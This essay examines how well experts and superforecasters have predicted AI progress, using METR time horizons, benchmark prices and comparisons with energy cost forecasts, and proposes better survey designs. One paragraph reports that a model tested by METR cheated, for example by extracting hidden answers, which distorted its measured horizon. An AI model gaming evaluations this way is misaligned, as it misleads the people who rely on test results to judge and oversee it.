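Test scores stop being informative once models approach 100%, so forecasters increasingly use a measure without a ceiling. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it from more than a hundred software tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, times skilled people on each task and fits a curve to the models' successes and failures. For a task that takes a person time t,

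chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where h is the 50% time horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × 4^(-1/β), which can be far shorter. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8.

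Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long the 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The table compares the median forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, with two trend rules that start from 1.5 hours.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
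| Public, median | 3 hours |
| Experts, median | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters, median | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| Growing tenfold a year | 7.5 hours |

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast. A horizon 13% longer would also exceed the superforecasters' median, and more than seven months of the year remained.

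The experts' median matches the forecast from a seven-month doubling time, which was METR's estimate before it revised its tasks in January 2026. The faster rate was also public. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that revision, put growth at about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The experts may have expected the same slowdown, much as the second wind panel expected costs to stop falling so quickly.

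Growth in time horizons has not slowed so far. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. That figure is not comparable with the panel's forecasts of 3 to 4 hours, because it is a 50% horizon rather than an 80% one and comes from a new and harder set of tasks. At GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons, 27 hours at 50% would correspond to about 5 hours at 80%. But the ratio varies between models and tasks, so this only suggests that the panel's medians were too low.

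Measuring the outcome has become harder too. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its revised task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden answers. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

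*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that plausible errors in the human task times behind the measure could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace. The same errors would change the doubling time by less than 10%, so forecasts of the growth rate are easier to score than forecasts of the horizon itself.

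A constant doubling time for AI time horizons does not necessarily mean that AI is improving at a constant rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzes 228 tasks and 26 models and finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the trend past 30 minutes is assuming that AI will improve faster than before.

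### Scoring forecasts before they are due

Todd, who is also on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

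Todd's own forecasts were higher than most of the panel's but often still too low. In August 2025, he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. He gave a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He did better on the 80% time horizon, forecasting 6 hours for the end of 2026. He attributes his early errors mainly to the fact that he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

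Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

Scoring forecasts early makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A record score can only rise, so it may pass a low December forecast by July, but a high forecast can't be ruled out until the deadline. If half of a panel's forecasts were too low and half too high, a reviewer in October could find many of the underestimates and none of the overestimates. Todd notes that his own median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. The 2025 survey's scores avoid this problem because all its deadlines had passed. Five of its seven medians for benchmarks, revenue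 and public concern were too low, but two of those five were within 3% of the result.

Some of the panel's misses were also measured on small tests. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score in 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14%. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented on the article that the set contained 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With only 15 problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was too low for the question asked, but the small number of problems makes AI's improvement look more sudden than it was.

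In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark trends, including an extrapolation by Todd, greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published on research tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

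Todd and Naam could both be right. The panel forecast scores on named benchmarks, and those forecasts are just as wrong even if real work is much harder than the benchmarks. Naam's ratios also combine several differences, because the benchmark figures were converted from a general index of AI ability and the companies' tasks are not METR's. His evidence matters more to anyone who uses a benchmark forecast to predict when AI will replace researchers.

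*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, overestimated progress on a coding benchmark but, by one estimate, underestimated revenue. Commenters on tdo's page noted that it required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best model scored about 75%. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. The scenario gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion. He also cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario, that events overall have moved at 70–90% of its pace.

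### Adoption and jobs

Prominent people have made forecasts that greatly overestimated AI progress. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks 12 widely publicised predictions, five of which had come due by August 2026. Only the one about Olympiad gold came true. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

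The site chooses the predictions that attract the most attention, so one success in five is not an estimate of how often AI forecasts come true. Bold claims attract attention partly because few other people believe them. None of the four predictions came with a probability, so nobody can tell whether the forecasters were overconfident or meant only that the outcome was possible.

The survey panels have been more cautious about jobs. LEAP's median expert expects people with up to a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040, close to the current share but about half the 15% share in 2019 and 2023. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and that none has appeared. Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern. Their median forecast had 2% of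 Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Adoption forecasts have missed in both directions. Companies bought more AI and used it for more tasks than forecasters expected, but predictions that it would soon replace whole occupations failed. For example, a hospital can buy software that reads scans and still need radiologists for their other work.

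## What the record implies for asking experts about AI progress

Experts expected solar panels and batteries to stay far more expensive than they did, and most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress too. This suggests a simple remedy, which is to take whatever experts say about AI and raise it. The argument is:

1. Experts underestimated progress in fast-improving, mass-produced technologies.
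2. AI is a technology of that kind.
3. Experts therefore underestimate AI progress, and people who use their forecasts should shift them upward.

### Recognising a fast-improving technology in advance

The claim that past experts underestimated progress is true partly because of hindsight. Forecasts for technologies chosen because they improved quickly will tend to be too low, since surprising progress is part of why those technologies were chosen. In 2007, solar panel prices had been flat for most of a decade. After 2014, wind costs fell much faster than their long-run rate, and US wind costs then rose after 2019.

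Experts have often underestimated progress in mass-produced products, such as solar panels and batteries. Mass production is the best candidate for a trait that forecasters could use to identify such cases in advance, but it isn't fully reliable. Electrolyser stacks are also mass-produced, yet whole electrolyser projects have cost about twice what experts forecast.

### How closely AI resembles solar panels

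AI companies are expanding even faster than the solar industry did. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023.

AI also has some of the traits that go with rapid learning. In geothermal power, where costs have risen, much of the know-how stays with local drilling crews. One interviewee in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* said a crew needs two years to become fully effective. An AI company, by contrast, can run identical copies of a model on thousands of factory-made chips. Its customers still have to adapt the model to their own work, much as installers fit solar panels to individual roofs.

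The comparison is weaker on measurement because AI performance has no agreed unit, whereas a kilowatt-hour of storage meant the same thing in 2010 as in 2025. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. That overall figure depends on the mix of tasks, since the success rate is 79% for checking training runs but 25% for complex coding on the systems that run trained models. It suggests a 50% time horizon of two to three hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks.

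At an 80% success rate, Naam's figures imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI, compared with 26.7 hours for the best models in his estimate from benchmarks. Some of the gap may come from real tasks that were impossible to complete. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

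Benchmarks also have maximum scores, so forecasters can't correct a predicted score by multiplying it. Doubling a forecast of 60%, for example, gives an impossible 120%. Even without any correction, some respondents to the 2025 survey forecast RE-Bench scores above the maximum, which Epoch AI calculates is about 1.82.

Time horizons have no ceiling in principle, but the available tasks can become too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra notes that the model had already solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours.

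The faster trend in time horizons began only in 2024, so the record is too short for Farmer and Lafond's error formula to give a range. Testing more models each year would measure volatility better, but estimates of the long-run rate depend mainly on how many years the record covers.

Unlike solar panels, AI can also speed up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of this effect, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

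Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also cautions that overall progress will probably be slower than the growth in measures such as the number of experiments its researchers run. If the effect grows, though, even a forecast based on the recent trend will be too low.

Limits on spending could have the opposite effect. If Anthropic's computing bill, now about $40 billion a year, kept quadrupling every year, it would reach $10 trillion in four years, roughly 8% of the world's economic output. Growth in spending has to slow well before then, and a shortage of chips or electricity could slow it sooner. The energy record can't show which effect will be larger.

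### The price of a fixed level of AI performance

The closest counterpart in AI to the price per watt of a solar panel is the price of reaching a fixed score on a fixed test. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this price has fallen 13-fold a year. For each of five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, they calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years.

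One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in PhD-level science. The cost of scoring 75% on it fell from about $0.30 per question in January 2025 to $0.0004 just under 18 months later.

Roodman and Bye say that AI's price is falling 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries, which makes sense if they are comparing logarithmic rates. In that case, a one-year forecast of AI prices has to cover as much proportional change as an 18-year forecast of battery prices.

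But 13-fold is an average, so it is a poor forecast for some prices. The GPQA price, for example, fell about 80-fold a year. Prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a level of performance, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

Suppose answering a question at a new level of performance costs $1. If the price kept falling 75-fold a year, it would be $0.0002 after two years. If the rate instead slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over those two years, the price would be $0.003, or 16 times as much.

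Estimates also vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objects that AI companies lose money and subsidise their users, so prices may have fallen faster than costs. Solar panel prices have the same problem when panels are sold below cost. But subsidies can't explain most of the fall in the GPQA price. Even if companies charged the full cost in January 2025 and only a tenth of it in mid-2026, the cost would still have fallen more than 70-fold.

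Finished work also needs retries and human checking. If a job takes $10 of AI and $10 of checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI only lowers the total from $20 to about $10.80. Benchmark prices are therefore a poor guide to the price of finished work, just as panel prices were to the price of rooftop solar power in the United States.

### How much the assumed rate matters

Kinniment and colleagues report a 50% time horizon of 27 hours. From there, the horizon after one year would be about 270 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months (27 × 2^(12/3.6)), but about 89 hours if it doubled every seven months, METR's 2025 estimate of the doubling time (27 × 2^(12/7)).

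| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 7 months | 89 hours | 290 hours |

An expert who knows exactly what today's models can do could still be wrong by a factor of three after one year and nine after two, just by choosing the wrong trend. Energy forecasts are less sensitive to the choice of trend over such short periods. If a forecaster couldn't decide whether solar panel prices were falling by 8% or 15% a year, the two forecasts for the following year would differ by only 8%.

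Errors in measuring the current horizon matter less for scoring. ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, but this would raise both the starting figure and later measurements, so it would mostly cancel out. However, if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

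### Why a wider range is safer than a fixed correction

No single correction fits the energy record, because cost forecasts were several times too high for solar panels and too low for Western reactors. Correcting for experts' pessimism about solar panels can make an optimistic forecast for another technology worse. For example, halving the final cost in the International Energy Agency's geothermal projection would turn an 80% fall into a 90% fall, even though geothermal costs have been rising.

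Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd underestimated AI partly because he thought about benchmark gains in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected this and other mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts then became more accurate. Adjusting his later forecasts to offset his earlier errors would correct for the same mistakes twice.

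Suppose a panel's median forecast is a time horizon of 100 hours, with a 10th–90th percentile range of 50 to 200 hours. One user doubles all three figures, and another keeps the median but widens the range to 25–400 hours. The table gives the interval score for each range, with distances measured in doublings. As before, lower scores are better.

| Actual horizon | Original, 50–200 | Doubled, 100–400 | Widened, 25–400 |
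|---|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | 12 | 22 | 4 |
| 50 hours | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 100 hours | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 400 hours | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 800 hours | 22 | 12 | 14 |

Doubling the forecast scores 2 points better than widening it if progress is fast, but 8 or 18 points worse if progress is slow. If the only possible outcomes were 50 and 400 hours, doubling would be better only for someone more than 80% sure of 400.

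The wider range may be too vague to help with a decision, and it leaves the median unchanged. Someone with good evidence that the panel tends to err in one direction could raise only the top of the range. A range of 50–400 scores 3 for any outcome inside it.

### Designing a better survey

Organisers should show experts a trend extrapolation and ask them for reasons to depart from it. Trend extrapolations did better than experts for most of the energy technologies on which researchers have directly compared the two, and experts may not notice how far their answers depart from a trend. In spring 2026, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030. Together, these answers imply that the horizon would double only every 29 to 39 months after 2026.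 The medians come from separate questions, so it is possible that no individual expert expected such a sharp slowdown.

Experts can anchor on the extrapolation they are shown, as they may have done with the default starting cost in the first wind survey. Organisers also have to decide which trend to show. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th–80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, she thought this forecast was much too low. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, which is within her January range, although METR measured it on different tasks.

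To reduce these problems, organisers can ask for an estimate before showing at least two trends. They should also ask for checkable reasons. For example, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A panel could forecast that share, and organisers could later see whether growth slowed as the share rose.

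Experts should give percentiles as well as a median. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as they do. Assuming it arrives this century, the institute's experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median alone doesn't show how uncertain they were. Percentile ranges tend to be too narrow, but asking experts how confident they are in their ranges improved calibration in other fields.

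Organisers also have to report exactly what they asked. For its first report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the closest match to reality. The report said that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but 23% was their average forecast of the share of the panel that would choose it.

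An answer of 23% can reflect very different beliefs. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and so see no chance of a majority choosing it. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will, which averages to the same answer. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error. Its later question about artificial general intelligence asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree it exists. This is a single event, although the outcome still depends on who is on the panel.

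Forecasts should also be conditional on computing power and investment, just as the solar forecasts should have been conditional on deployment. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the growth of computing power "the key to AI progress". Organisers can ask for one forecast assuming high spending, another assuming low spending, and the probability of each spending level, so that they can score the result. The difference between the two forecasts doesn't show what extra spending would achieve, because companies may spend more when AI is already improving quickly.

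Asking experts to forecast inputs makes it easier to explain errors later. In the 2007 solar survey, a question about future solar panel production would have made the errors easier to explain. AI experts could forecast computing budgets and how much AI's own research will speed up progress, as Greenblatt did. But companies keep much of this information secret, and extra questions take up experts' time.

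Researchers can repeat a survey to see whether experts learn, and score the answers to see whom to trust. The institute has twice asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months, the average rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters who answered both times. Nobody can score these answers until 2040, so a panel also needs questions that can be scored in a year or two. However, skill on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones.

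The measures can also change between surveys. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an increase from 170 tasks to 228, with about twice as many long tasks. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk ratings, which left one of that year's survey questions without an answer. Organisers should therefore decide in advance what to do if a measure changes or disappears.

The solar specialists forecast efficiency better than price, so a panel on AI progress should include people who know about chip supply, finance and business adoption as well as machine learning. However, a mix of professions may add less variety to the forecasts than organisers hope. In the first three rounds of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, only 32 of 408 comparisons between professional groups showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance alone.

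### An example question

The question below is about price because a price can keep falling, whereas measuring a 270-hour time horizon would require a large set of very long tasks. The mid-2026 price may already be out of date. The organisers should update it and both extrapolations before sending the question out, because an old revenue figure probably lowered some forecasts in the 2025 survey.

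> On 31 December 2027, what will be the lowest price, in US dollars per million questions, at which an AI model that the public can pay to use scores at least 75% on GPQA Diamond? We will use Epoch AI's estimate, made with its September 2026 method, or calculate the price ourselves with its public code if it has not published one by 31 March 2028. We will not adjust for inflation. The price in mid-2026 was about $400. (1) What is the probability that OpenAI and Anthropic together will spend at least three times as much on computing in 2027 as in 2026, according to Epoch AI? (2) If they do, what price does the actual price have a 10% chance of falling below, what price does it have a 10% chance of exceeding, and what is your median? (3) If they do not, what are your answers for the same three prices? (4) The price at the end of 2027 will be about $9 if it falls 13-fold a year from mid-2026,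 or about $39 if it falls 4.7-fold a year. Would you like to revise your answers? We will keep both versions. What is your main reason for expecting a price different from each of these figures, and what could we observe by mid-2027 that would show you were wrong?
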